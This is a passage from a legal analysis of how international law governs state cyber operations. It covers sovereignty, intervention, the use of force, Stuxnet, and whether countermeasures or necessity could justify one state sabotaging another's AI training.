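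China's speech at the session focused on humanitarian law. Its delegate said that cyber conflicts already make it hard to distinguish war from peace and civilians from combatants, and that the involvement of large technology companies makes this harder. This problem is real and would affect AI developers that work closely with armed forces, but it is a reason to work out how the law protects such companies, and perhaps when they lose that protection, rather than to delay the discussion.

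Other governments rejected the militarisation argument. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, said that applying humanitarian law does not increase the risk of conflict and that failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected. Brazil argued that if recognising humanitarian law in cyberspace legitimised cyber warfare, "the very existence" of that law would legitimise the use of force. Ireland said that humanitarian law limits suffering once a conflict exists and does not address whether starting the conflict was justified.

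These replies are convincing about humanitarian law, which restrains both sides and does not authorise either to start a war. They do not answer Cuba's argument about self-defence, because Article 51 does permit force that would otherwise be illegal, and reading it broadly for cyber operations could lead to more violence. Ukraine replied that the right of self-defence applies whatever means the attacker uses. That is hard to dispute when an operation kills many people, because the harm is the same as if the attacker had used bombs. For lesser operations, Chinese caution about escalation seems reasonable, and a high threshold for armed attack would address it without exempting cyber operations from the Charter.

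Neither China nor Russia has rejected humanitarian law outright. Both had experts in the UN group that reported in 2021. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, the group's consensus report noted that this law applies only in armed conflict and called for further study of how and when its principles apply to technology. Supporters of applying the law in cyberspace can cite the report as acceptance, and China and Russia can use its call for study as a reason to wait.

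### Who did it, and what may the victim do?

Russia's complaints about attribution (deciding which state is responsible for an operation) are more specific than those about humanitarian law. Its 2023 concept would bar states from blaming another state solely because an operation came from that state's territory or infrastructure, and would require them to substantiate their accusations. In July 2026 Russia asked the Global Mechanism to include a norm on providing evidence in its list of rules for responsible behaviour.

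Part of this is uncontroversial, since the location of a hijacked server proves little about who used it. Russia could cite UN expert reports of 2015 and 2021 in support. Indonesia and Malawi, neither of which sponsored the Russian concept, also asked for attribution to rest on objective standards or credible evidence. Western governments mostly resist a duty to publish their evidence, since doing so may reveal how their intelligence agencies work. Jeremy Wright said in his 2018 speech that international law imposes no such duty.

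It is harder to settle who decides when the evidence is enough. Lumiste reports that Russian delegates have accused Western states of acting as "arbitrators" who name culprits on a "highly likely" basis. *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, an article in a Russian academic journal, calls current attribution speculative and subjective and says it could be used to damage a rival's image. But without an impartial body, an accused state can dismiss any evidence as insufficient. Russia's concept includes a verification mechanism under UN auspices but leaves the details to negotiators. The Russian delegation also told the July session that it would reject any system in which some states report to others on how they implement the voluntary norms, so it is doubtful that Russia would accept intrusive checks on its own cyber operations.

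Countermeasures depend on attribution, because a state may direct them only at the state responsible for the wrong. Neither the Chinese papers of 2021 and 2026 nor Russia's concept mentions countermeasures, so the two governments' objection has to be inferred. A victim that takes countermeasures decides for itself who attacked it and whether the attack was unlawful, then breaks an obligation in return. Governments that distrust Western attributions have good reason not to encourage this. China's wording on the right of defence also refers to measures "under the framework of the UN Charter", and the Charter contains no general rule on countermeasures, which come from customary law.

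Russia's concept would restrict even milder responses. It calls unsubstantiated accusations inadmissible, "in particular" when states use them to impose sanctions. Many sanctions are retorsion, which requires no prior breach. In July 2026 the European Union imposed its largest package of cyber sanctions, including on people and organisations with links to Russia. According to RIA Novosti's *Россия довела до ЕС свою позицию по мирному использованию киберпространства* (2026), Moscow rejected the accusations as unfounded and told EU officials that it supports the peaceful use of cyberspace under the Charter. Russia's proposed rule would have required the EU to prove its accusations before imposing the sanctions, but it is unclear who would have judged the proof.

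### Objections to the Tallinn Manual

Russian official documents and statements contain no trace of the Tallinn Manual, according to Lumiste. The open criticism she found came from Russian commentators. Leonid Savin, writing on the website Geopolitika in 2017, described the manual's second edition as part of a "takeover of cyberspace" and as a tool for NATO states to impose their rules on others. A 2020 article for the Russian International Affairs Council placed the manual on "NATO's Baltic Cyber Front".

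The official objection is to the kind of process that produced the manual. When France launched the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration on cybersecurity that companies and civil society groups could join, the Russian foreign ministry found its message close to Russia's own approach but criticised it for putting states and non-state actors "on an equal footing". The manual, written by independent experts, gives non-state actors an even larger role. The Chinese papers do not mention the manual either. In its 2026 paper, China opposes "small-circle governance" and says that no country should unilaterally impose rules on others. This could apply to the manual but is at least as likely to refer to Western technology alliances.

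The complaint about who wrote the manual has some basis, and not only Russians have made it. An article for ICDS (2013), an Estonian think tank, noted that the first edition's drafters regularly consulted the military manuals of only four countries: Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. The Dutch consultations with other governments gave the second edition a wider base. A narrow group of authors is a reason to check the manual's claims against what states do and say, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is wrong.

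The manual's first edition, from 2013, defined a cyberattack, for the purposes of humanitarian law, as an operation likely to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The Russian scholar G. G. Shinkaretskaya, whose work the Russian journal article reviews, objects that such definitions miss operations that cause no physical damage. The article supports extending humanitarian law to operations that disable systems without destroying them. This would protect more computers than the 2013 definition does, but it fits poorly with Moscow's official caution about applying that law to cyberspace. By contrast, Rusinova (2022), another Russian scholar, argues that some governments stretch legal terms so far that their statements serve mainly to deter rivals and lose legal significance.

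### A broad prohibition with few agreed consequences

If a foreign agency disabled a computing cluster in China, China could use the position in the 2021 papers to call the intrusion and the damage wrongful, without showing that anyone was coerced or that the cluster was critical. Under the general law of state responsibility, it could then demand that the other state stop and make reparation. A victim state that took Britain's view could make these claims only if the operation had broken another rule.

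If the other state denied involvement, China's papers would offer little guidance. In them, China calls for dialogue and consultation but sets no standard of proof and does not say whether it may take countermeasures. Russia's concept adds consultations between the national bodies that respond to computer attacks, which might help resolve a misunderstanding but would hardly stop a deliberate saboteur. The Security Council could act in a serious case unless a permanent member vetoed the action. China could rely on the customary law of countermeasures, although it has never endorsed that law in these papers. The accused state could then defend itself by quoting China's appeals for prudence and Russia's demand for evidence.

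## What do the rules on intervention and force still forbid?

A government that denies a rule of sovereignty, as Britain does, still accepts two general limits on its peacetime operations against another state's computers. It may not coerce that state in matters the state is entitled to decide for itself, or use force against it. On the British view, an operation that does neither is lawful unless a treaty specifically forbids it. How much freedom Britain gained in 2018 therefore depends on how broadly one reads "coercion" and "force", and governments disagree about both.

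### What counts as intervention

The usual definition of prohibited intervention comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua*, a case about American support for rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Braverman relied on it in her 2022 speech. To be prohibited, an intervention must concern matters that a state is permitted "to decide freely", such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also use "methods of coercion in regard to such choices".

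Lawyers call the protected matters a state's *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* collects national positions on what this covers. New Zealand includes taxation, policing and border control, and the Czech Republic includes court proceedings and the opening of embassies. On the usual view, a matter leaves the reserved domain to the extent that the state has international obligations about it. For example, a state that has promised by treaty to destroy its chemical weapons can't claim that keeping them is its own free choice. Costa Rica takes a broader view, saying that new international commitments do not remove the protection and that private as well as public bodies may carry out the protected choices.

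The Court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention, but Chatham House's research paper found no generally accepted definition of the word in international law. Governments agree that force is always coercive and that criticism, persuasion and ordinary diplomacy are not. Sabotage without a demand falls between these extremes, and governments' definitions differ on whether it is coercive.

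### Compelling a decision or taking away control

On the narrow reading, one state coerces another by making it act, or refrain from acting, against its will. The Netherlands wrote in 2019 that the goal "must be to effect change in the behaviour of the target state". Norway said in 2021 that temporarily shutting down another country's power supply is intervention if the attacker does so "in order to compel that State to take a course of action". Canada has a broader definition but gives a similar example, in which an attack on a major gas pipeline makes the victim change its position in energy negotiations.

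A saboteur often wants a machine to fail and may not care what the owner's government decides afterwards. A government that thinks the failure was an accident has no reason to give way to anyone. The narrow reading can still cover sabotage that breaks equipment a state needs for a particular act, because the state is then forced not to carry out that act. Braverman gave the examples of delaying an election and preventing a government from distributing tax revenue. But the narrow reading is hard to apply when the attack prevents no particular government act.

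Her own reading covers those cases. She said that coercion includes "depriving a State of its freedom of control" over protected matters, even where nobody can identify a specific course of conduct that the attacker forced or prevented. Australia had used nearly the same test in 2020. That same year, New Zealand required an intention to deprive the victim of control but was willing to infer it from the effects, which makes intention easier to prove when the attacker has never said what it wanted. One of New Zealand's examples of possible intervention is deliberately causing significant damage or loss of functionality in a state's electricity network, with no mention of a demand.

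The African Union's 2024 position is broad in a different way. It defines coercion as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will" of another state, even if the victim keeps some choice or the attempt fails. It therefore covers threats and failed attacks, but because it refers to the victim's will, it is awkward to apply to sabotage that the victim never discovers. Germany's test is stricter, requiring that the attacker intend to intervene and that the victim's will be "manifestly bent". The United States has called the non-intervention rule "relatively narrow", but in 2021 it added coercive interference with vaccine research or ventilators during a pandemic to its usual example of elections.

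Gary Corn, who argued against a sovereignty rule in 2017, also treats intention as decisive. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, he and Eric Jensen write that corrupting a rival's AI data may be coercive if the attacker intends to dictate the rival's actions or to deprive it of some protected prerogative. This test fits both readings. In practice, intent is hard to prove because covert saboteurs don't disclose their aims.

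### Four protected sectors

Braverman thought governments needed examples as well as definitions, so she described operations in four sectors that could be unlawful. She said each case would depend on its facts.

- **Energy:** cutting off power to housing, health care, education, civil administration or banking; stopping the energy supply chain at national level by damaging or blocking pipelines, interchanges and depots; or preventing power stations from operating.
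- **Essential medical care:** disrupting the dispatch of ambulances, shutting down hospital computers, or interrupting the supply of essential medicines and vaccines.
- **Economic stability:** disrupting the networks that a state needs to conduct monetary policy or collect taxes, or the systems that support lending, saving and insurance across the economy.
- **Democratic processes:** disrupting an election count to change the result, or preventing the election altogether, for example by making voter registration fail.

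Most governments cite interference in elections as an example of prohibited intervention. Energy was a new example for Britain, since the only power station in Wright's speech was a nuclear reactor, which he used to illustrate the use of force.

In her general statements about the sectors, she refers to "covert" operations. This fits the wide reading better, because a government can hardly yield to an attacker that hides its identity and makes no demand. She also says that the operation must act "coercively", so her examples are not automatically unlawful. But under her definition, an operation that takes control of the energy supply away from a state meets that condition.

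Suppose one state's operators black out a region of another country for a night, make no demand and break nothing. If there is no sovereignty rule and coercion means compelling a decision, the operation is probably lawful. On Braverman's reading it is probably unlawful, at least if the region is large enough, since she said scale and effect matter. Canada or Germany might also consider the blackout unlawful, as a violation of sovereignty.

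Britain has therefore given up part of the freedom it gained by denying a sovereignty rule, and the restriction applies to its own National Cyber Force as well as to its enemies. In return, if another state cut power to a British region, Britain could demand reparation and take countermeasures instead of relying on retorsion. This was presumably part of the purpose, since Braverman said that more detail about unlawful conduct would make it clearer when "robust measures" are justified in response.

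The remaining freedom mostly concerns targets that matter to a company but not to running a country. Wiping a furniture retailer's computers doesn't obviously deprive the state of control over anything it decides. A larger company might be different. Switzerland, which recognises a sovereignty rule, said in 2021 that paralysing a "systemically relevant" company could also be economic coercion.

The wide reading of coercion fits awkwardly with Britain's demand that any prohibition be "clearly established". Braverman accepted that the precise boundaries of coercion "are yet to crystallise". British officials treat disagreement about the content of a sovereignty rule as a reason to doubt that the rule exists, but they accept the rule on intervention despite similar disagreement. They can fairly reply that every state accepts a rule on intervention and that governments argue only about its limits.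 But a blackout without a demand is one of the disputed cases, and a state accused of causing one could cite Britain's own standard in its defence.

A test based on loss of control also needs a limit, because sanctions reduce a government's control over its economy. The Court in *Nicaragua* did not regard the American trade embargo as a breach of the rule against intervention, and Braverman listed sanctions among the responses that are always lawful. The best explanation is that a state imposing sanctions withholds trade it is normally free to refuse, whereas a saboteur disables something that belongs to someone else.

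### The scale-and-effects test

The UN Charter does not define force, but CCDCOE's *Use of force* notes that the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban in Article 2(4) beyond armed force, so the ban does not cover economic or political pressure. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the ban applies whatever weapon a state uses. A cyber operation can therefore count as force, but only if its results resemble those of armed force.

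According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, the Court in *Nicaragua* looked at "scale and effects" to decide whether a use of force was grave enough to be an armed attack. The Tallinn Manual borrowed the phrase to decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force at all. Under this test, a cyber operation counts as force if a physical operation with similarly serious results would count. The Dutch government saw "no reason not to take the same approach", and Australia, Canada, Germany and Sweden make the same comparison.

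To apply the test, a lawyer establishes what the operation did, or what those who carried it out could reasonably expect it to do. Australia counts indirect consequences as well as direct ones. The lawyer then asks whether causing the same results with bombs or mines would have been a use of force. For doubtful cases, Norway suggests considering how severe, immediate, direct and measurable the consequences were, how invasive the operation was, whether it was military in character, and what it targeted. The Netherlands regards such factors as indications rather than binding criteria. Some are also hard to apply, particularly measurability. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) points out that the damage from a cyber operation is difficult to quantify.

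The test works best when a cyber operation is obviously comparable to a physical attack. Israel gives the example of an operation that reprograms railway controls so that trains collide. Wright compared disabling an air traffic control system with bombing the control tower, assuming that civilian aircraft would crash in both cases.

### Stuxnet

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had entered the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It searched for the specific controllers that ran the centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium. It then changed the speed of the rotors until centrifuges failed, while the operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere, mostly without harming them. Press reports attributed it to the United States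 and Israel, but neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

Many lawyers call Stuxnet a use of force because it broke machines. If foreign agents had blown up 1,000 centrifuges, hardly anyone would doubt that their state had used force, and the scale-and-effects test treats Stuxnet the same way. The test would not count Stuxnet's harmless infections elsewhere as uses of force, although a supporter of pure sovereignty might object to each of them.

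Some of the experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual thought the damage at Natanz even amounted to an armed attack. An August 2026 opinion article in The National, an Emirati newspaper, also classes Stuxnet as an armed attack, along with the 2015 cyberattacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine. The Ukrainian example is less convincing, because the article itself says only death, injury or substantial physical destruction could justify a military response, and the 2015 power cuts lasted a few hours.

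Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in a state's nuclear plant. The best argument against calling this force is that the ban may cover only acts above a minimum level of gravity, as some lawyers believe, and that nobody was hurt and Iran replaced the broken machines. But the damage seems well above any minimum meant to exclude trivial incidents.

Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially called Stuxnet a use of force. Brazil wrote in 2021 that, as generally understood, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on the use of force. Governments have not explained their silence over Stuxnet, but some of the reasons can be guessed. Iran played down the damage, and a formal complaint would have drawn attention to work that the Security Council had told it to suspend. If they had spoken, the United States and Israel would have had to deny responsibility, admit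 a breach or claim self-defence. The United States, unlike most governments, also holds that any unlawful use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence, so by calling Stuxnet unlawful force it would have accepted that Iran could respond with force. Other states had little to gain from accusing either country. The silence is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought the operation lawful.

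The rule on intervention may not have covered Stuxnet. From 2006 the Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment, so Iran was arguably not free to decide for itself whether to enrich uranium, though Iran rejected the Council's resolutions as unlawful. If that argument is right, then of Britain's two limits, Stuxnet could have broken only the ban on force.

### Force without physical damage

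Governments broadly agree that an operation can count as a use of force if it kills people or destroys property on a sufficient scale. They disagree about whether an operation that stops a banking system or a telephone network without damaging it can also count.

The United States told the UN experts in 2021 that states should consider injury, death, and property damage or destruction when judging whether a cyber operation is a use of force. Denmark says the answer depends "primarily" on the physical scale and effects. Israel asks whether physical damage, injury or death was to be expected, but in 2020 it left room for further study of operations that cause none of these. Britain's 2021 statement refers to "the same or similar effects" as kinetic means. That wording doesn't settle whether a long shutdown of the banks would qualify, a question Matthew Waxman had raised after Wright's speech.

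France, by contrast, said in 2019 that it "does not rule out" treating an operation without physical effects as force. It would consider where the operation came from, whether the military was behind it, how far it intruded, what it was meant to achieve and what it targeted. Its examples include penetrating military systems to weaken French defences and financing people to carry out cyberattacks against France. The second example is hard to reconcile with *Nicaragua*, where the Court held that merely funding the rebels was not a use of force.

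The Netherlands does not rule out that an operation with "a very serious financial or economic impact" could count as force. Norway said in 2021 that malware may amount to force if it severely disrupts power grids or telecommunications, or destabilises the financial system. Ireland wrote in 2023 that significantly impairing critical infrastructure may be enough. Italy and Finland are undecided. Italy calls the loss of functionality "controversial" as a ground for finding force, though it thinks society's dependence on computers could justify including it. Finland says that the collapse of a state's financial system raises a question that "merits further consideration".

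Supporters of the wider view argue that the Charter's drafters could not have foreseen how much harm a state might do without physically damaging anything. Ireland argues that the treaty should be read in light of its purpose, and general terms in long-lasting treaties can change their meaning over time. However, the drafters' decision to leave out economic pressure counts against the wider view. Its supporters can distinguish sanctions from sabotage, as with intervention, but that distinction depends on the means used, while the scale-and-effects test is supposed to depend on results. A test based only on effects would treat sanctions and malware the same if either could bring down the same bank. France's criteria partly solve this problem because they cover the attacker and the intrusion as well as the harm.

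For now, purely economic harm is unlikely to count as force. Governments that accept the possibility say only that it may qualify, and according to CCDCOE, no victim has called a non-destructive operation a use of force. Corn and Jensen also think data poisoning is unlikely to qualify. A long winter blackout would be different because people could die of cold or in hospitals without power. Under a test that includes indirect consequences, those deaths would count even if every generator still worked.

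### The text that states dropped in 2025

Governments had a chance to clarify the threshold for a use of force in the last months of the UN working group that ended in July 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher name Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland among the states that wanted the final report to include specific language on when a cyber operation crosses it. Israel and Russia were among those that resisted, arguing that states disagreed on the question. According to The National, negotiators removed a proposed sentence on the subject after objections.

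The sentence might not have resolved much. The Netherlands leaves open the possibility that grave economic harm counts as force, while Britain compares cyber operations with kinetic ones, so wording that suited both would probably have given little guidance on operations that disrupt banks or cause blackouts. Israel's own position accepts that cyber operations can be force, so its resistance must have had another reason. An agreed threshold would have weakened Russia's argument that existing law does not apply automatically and that states need a new treaty.

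Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that the first draft contained little on how international law applies and that successive edits removed even this. Braverman had recommended naming protected sectors, but Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* records that Russia opposed listing sectors such as health care, energy and finance as critical infrastructure, and the final report omitted the list. The final report mentions a threshold of force but does not specify where it lies.

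The Global Mechanism has since taken over the subject, but neither of its two thematic groups is devoted to law. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes one group as dealing with threats to critical infrastructure and the other as dealing with the capacities that states need to protect it. Governments could use the first group to discuss which attacks on power or finance amount to force, but Israel and Russia would have the same reasons to object to an agreed answer.

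## What could justify sabotage that would otherwise be unlawful?

A state whose sabotage breaks a rule of international law can still argue that the circumstances justified it. The arguments most relevant to AI are countermeasures, necessity and self-defence. None is likely to succeed if the only complaint is that a rival is building powerful AI. The case for countermeasures is much stronger if the rival has itself broken international law, and some governments consider copying another country's model weights to be such a breach.

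The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the general rules on countermeasures and necessity. These articles, drafted by the International Law Commission, are not a treaty, but governments widely treat them as a guide to customary international law. Slovenia's government, for example, applied them to cyber activities in its 2026 position. On the usual reading, neither countermeasures nor necessity can excuse a use of force. A state that destroyed a rival's chips on the scale of Stuxnet would have to show self-defence or obtain authorisation from the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

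### What a countermeasure requires

A state may take countermeasures only against the state that wronged it, so it must first identify that state. The standard of proof is unsettled, though CCDCOE notes that international courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence". Anonymity in cyberspace makes it easier to retaliate against the wrong state, and a government that retaliates on an unfounded assessment may itself be responsible for an unlawful act. South Korea argued in 2025, as CADE reports, that this anonymity also puts victims at a disadvantage and so may make countermeasures necessary.

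ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which reports on a 2026 survey of allied positions, describes agreement that countermeasures are meant to induce compliance, not to punish. Slowing a competitor isn't a permitted aim either, although a government that also wants compliance could easily cite only that motive.

Under the United Nations articles, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. It need not be of the same kind as the wrong. Wright said that Britain could respond to a cyber intrusion by non-cyber means, and to a non-cyber wrong by cyber means. In principle, a state could disable servers in response to the unlawful seizure of its fishing boats, if the harm was comparable. The Czech Republic adds that countermeasures are available even without physical damage,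 which would matter to a victim whose model weights had disappeared from undamaged machines.

The articles also require states to choose, as far as possible, measures that allow them to resume performing their obligations later. Lawyers usually read this as a preference for reversible measures. Locking a rival out of its computing cluster for a month would satisfy that preference better than deleting its only copy of a model. Data poisoning is harder to justify, because even the saboteur may not know how to undo it.

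Governments have written a good deal about countermeasures in cyberspace. But Delerue observed in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* in 2025 that no state had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, though some may have carried one out without saying so. Delerue lists China, Cuba, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union as silent on countermeasures. China is also reluctant to discuss other subjects. Brazil has questioned whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures merely recorded existing custom.

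### If the rival has broken no rule

Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, conclude that Chinese AI research does not usually amount to prohibited intervention against the United States. In those cases, the research is not a prior wrong that the United States could answer with countermeasures. The same reasoning seems to apply to any country's AI research. No general treaty forbids a state from training a powerful model, and the rule on intervention protects a government's choice of technology policy.

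Fear of what a rival will do next doesn't justify sabotage. Austria holds that states cannot justify preventive cyber measures before a wrongful act has occurred. On that view, a state could not justify sabotaging a project on the ground that its finished model might later enable an attack. The result would be different if the rival's government threatened to use the model for an armed attack, because the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as the use of force.

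A more inventive argument would rely on due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used for wrongful cyber acts against other states. Most NATO allies accept this duty, and a government might claim that another state breaches it by tolerating a reckless AI laboratory. That claim would be weak if the laboratory had harmed nobody abroad, and Britain and the United States deny that the duty is binding in cyberspace. The claim would be stronger if the laboratory's systems had already begun breaking into foreign networks and the host government had refused to act.

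If a treaty limited AI training, exceeding the limit would be a wrongful act, and a party injured by it could consider countermeasures unless the treaty set out another procedure. Such a treaty might therefore give its parties a legal basis for sabotage that they lack today, and its drafters would have to decide whether they wanted it to.

### Must the saboteur give a warning?

Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the responsible state to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. The articles make an exception for urgent measures needed to preserve the victim's rights. Austria and the Czech Republic both accept the exception for cyber operations. Canada is less definite. In the text reproduced by CCDCOE, it says state practice still has to define the precise scope of the duty to notify.

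Britain claims a wider exception. Wright said that a state responding to covert cyber intrusion does not always have to give notice, because the law could not sensibly require it to expose "highly sensitive capabilities". He added that the secrecy must be necessary and proportionate to the original wrong. In its summary of the speech, Just Security found it unclear whether the exception covers all countermeasures or only responses to covert intrusions. The narrower reading is probably right, because Wright introduced the exception with a reference to covert intrusion.

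For AI sabotage, the need for secrecy is a more useful ground than urgency for acting without warning. A training run can last for months, which usually leaves time for a warning, but a warning would also give the target time to isolate its cluster and make extra copies of its files. A government that accepted only the urgency exception would often have to announce an operation that depended on surprise.

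Permanent secrecy is harder to reconcile with the purpose of countermeasures, which is to induce a state to comply with the law. A government that thinks its training run failed because of a software fault has no reason to change its conduct. The sabotaging state could explain itself privately afterwards, or choose an operation that ends the wrong directly, such as deleting stolen files. If it does neither, it is difficult to see how the operation would induce compliance.

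### Can an ally act for the victim?

A small state that loses valuable model weights may have nobody capable of mounting a cyber operation in reply. Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued in May 2019 that states not directly injured should be able to take countermeasures in support of the victim. Her wording suggested she was proposing a change in the law, but by 2021 Estonia was writing as though the law already allowed it, saying that countermeasures could be "either individual or collective".

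In September 2019 and again in 2021, France rejected the idea that uninjured states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Canada concluded in 2022 that there was too little state practice and opinio juris to permit this. It would let an ally supply technical or legal expertise at the victim's request, provided that the victim decides how to respond. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) similarly concludes that uninjured states may help if the help breaks no other rule, but may not take countermeasures themselves.

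Delerue shows that many of the other governments that seem to side with Estonia are addressing a different situation. Poland, Austria and Colombia accept countermeasures by uninjured states when the wrongdoer has breached an obligation owed to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*), such as the ban on aggression. Estonia's argument covers breaches of any kind of obligation, but it depends on a request from the victim.

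This matters for AI because stealing a company's model weights injures one state and would hardly count as breaching an obligation owed to all states. Austria says that cyber activities would rarely breach such an obligation. The Polish, Austrian and Colombian positions would therefore not help the victim of a theft. Costa Rica clearly accepts countermeasures at the victim's request for other breaches, and Ireland may do so. Denmark's wording is ambiguous. Britain committed itself to very little when it said in 2022 that states could consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" a victim's call for help.

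New Zealand said in 2020 that it was "open to the proposition" in limited circumstances. Its foreign ministry (MFAT) reports in *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) that it has since revised the statement on this subject, so the 2020 wording may no longer reflect the country's view. Estonia is also revising its position.

France and Canada appear to have the better reading of current law. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in neighbouring countries could justify proportionate countermeasures only by those countries, not by the United States. The precedent isn't conclusive, because the American response involved force and the victims had not asked for it. James Crawford, who oversaw the last stage of the Commission's work on state responsibility, thought that a request might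 have changed the outcome. But 22 of the 33 states whose positions Delerue examines say nothing on the question, so there is little support for a new right.

### From stolen weights to lawful sabotage

Suppose one state's intelligence agency copies a model's weights from a company in another state, without damaging anything or stopping the company's computers from working. Under the pure sovereignty view this is a violation, and Kurosaki explains that the victim state may therefore take countermeasures. The effects-based view probably doesn't cover the theft. Britain would find it harder still to call the theft unlawful, since copying a file doesn't force a government to change any decision.

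Kurosaki presents countermeasures as protection for AI infrastructure and doesn't discuss what the victim might attack in return. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the general rules. The victim could demand that the thief delete the copies and pay compensation. If the thief refused, the victim could suspend its own duty to respect the thief's sovereignty, perhaps by disrupting the computers on which the thief trains AI. Pure sovereignty would normally prohibit both the entry and the disruption, but the earlier theft would excuse them. A stricter sovereignty rule, by making the theft unlawful, can therefore also make sabotage lawful in response.

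The theft of a model could justify sabotage only in limited circumstances. Disabling a cluster that runs the stolen model would be easier to defend than ruining an unrelated project, because it is more directly connected to the theft and pressures the thief to give up what it took. Proportionality would also be hard to judge. The company still has its model and has lost only exclusive control of it, although that control may have been worth most of what it spent on training. If the thief's cluster is in a third country, the theft does not excuse violating that country's sovereignty.

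It is also unclear when the sabotage would have to stop. A victim must end its countermeasures once the responsible state has complied, but a thief can claim to have deleted a file while keeping a copy. The victim would have no reliable way to check without another intrusion, so it could keep disrupting the thief's training for a long time while maintaining, perhaps sincerely, that the thief had not yet made amends.

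Pure sovereignty could also give states pretexts for sabotage, because they spy on each other so widely. If every unauthorised entry is a wrongful act, most major powers have already wronged one another many times, and each could cite a past theft to justify an operation it wanted to carry out anyway. Proportionality limits this, since a minor intrusion permits only a minor response. But a theft of frontier model weights would not be minor, so it could justify a serious response.

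The states with the strictest rule against cyber intrusions may also be the least able to respond with countermeasures. The African Union declared unauthorised access unlawful, but its common position doesn't mention countermeasures, so a member would have to rely on general customary law to justify them. Many members have limited cyber capabilities and would need an ally to take countermeasures on their behalf. France, the other leading supporter of pure sovereignty, considers it unlawful for an ally to do so.

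A state that denies the sovereignty rule cannot justify countermeasures this way. Kurosaki gives the example of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. In 2023 Britain hosted a trial that linked the three countries' drones and retrained their AI models in flight. If an adversary had copied the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of sovereignty. It therefore could not have justified countermeasures and would have been left with only retorsion. The United States, which has avoided taking a clear position on the rule, has the same difficulty.

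On its own view, Britain needs no justification for disrupting a company's training run if the disruption is neither intervention nor force. But it could not lawfully respond with an operation that did amount to intervention unless the target state had first violated Britain's rights, and governments that accept the sovereignty rule would see even a milder response as a breach of sovereignty.

Britain also could not easily rely on China's view of the law to justify sabotage as a countermeasure. China stated in its 2021 papers that no state may spy on others by digital means, so a Chinese theft from a British laboratory would contradict China's own position. But countermeasures require the breach of an existing obligation, and Britain maintains that there is no obligation to refrain from such spying. In addition, very few of the officials whom Kasper and her colleagues consulted thought that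 a position paper binds the government that issued it.

### Necessity, clause by clause

Necessity is the more natural argument for a state that fears an unsafe AI project, because it does not depend on any wrong by the target. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight governments that accept it, or at least don't exclude it, for cyber operations: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. France says only that it "does not rule out" the plea, and Sweden expects it to be available rarely. Norway gives the example of disrupting an attack that passes through computers in a third country, even if the disruption violates that country's sovereignty.

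Article 25 of the United Nations articles is phrased as a prohibition: a state may not plead necessity unless it meets every condition.

The state must be protecting an "essential interest". The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, water supply and banking system as essential interests, and Germany counts protecting citizens from serious physical harm. A state that feared a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI would easily meet this condition. The claim would be much weaker if the state feared losing its technological lead, although it would probably describe that loss as a threat to national security.

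The peril must be "grave and imminent". Gravity is easier to establish than imminence, if the predicted disaster is large enough. Germany and the Netherlands say that the harm need not be physical. On imminence, the Netherlands requires a threat that is "objectively verifiable", and the Czech Republic requires evidence, reasonably available at the time, that clearly establishes the peril. Either standard would be hard to meet with forecasts of what a model might do after further training, particularly when experts disagree.

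The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary had stopped work on a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain to establish a grave and imminent peril. It added that a distant peril can count as imminent if its distance does not make it less certain. Supporters of sabotage could rely on this reasoning, but they would have to show that disaster was practically inevitable unless someone stopped the project. A serious probability of disaster might not be enough.

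Breaking the law must also be the "only way" to protect the interest. The saboteur would have to explain why negotiation, sanctions, export controls or a complaint to the Security Council could not work, and show that sabotage would help. A developer with backups can resume training, and other developers may be building similar systems, so the operation might only delay the danger. A short delay could help if it allowed time for an agreement or a safety fix, but the saboteur would need to say what it expected to happen in that time.

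The operation must not seriously impair an essential interest of the target state or of the international community. Governments' enthusiasm for AI makes this condition harder to meet. Kurosaki cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI capabilities free from foreign control. Kurosaki also cites a British plan that calls computing infrastructure for AI "critical strategic assets". A target state could use such language to argue that its training cluster is an essential interest. The saboteur might reply that nobody has an essential interest in finishing a system that endangers everyone, including the target's own population. That is a good reply if the saboteur can prove the danger.

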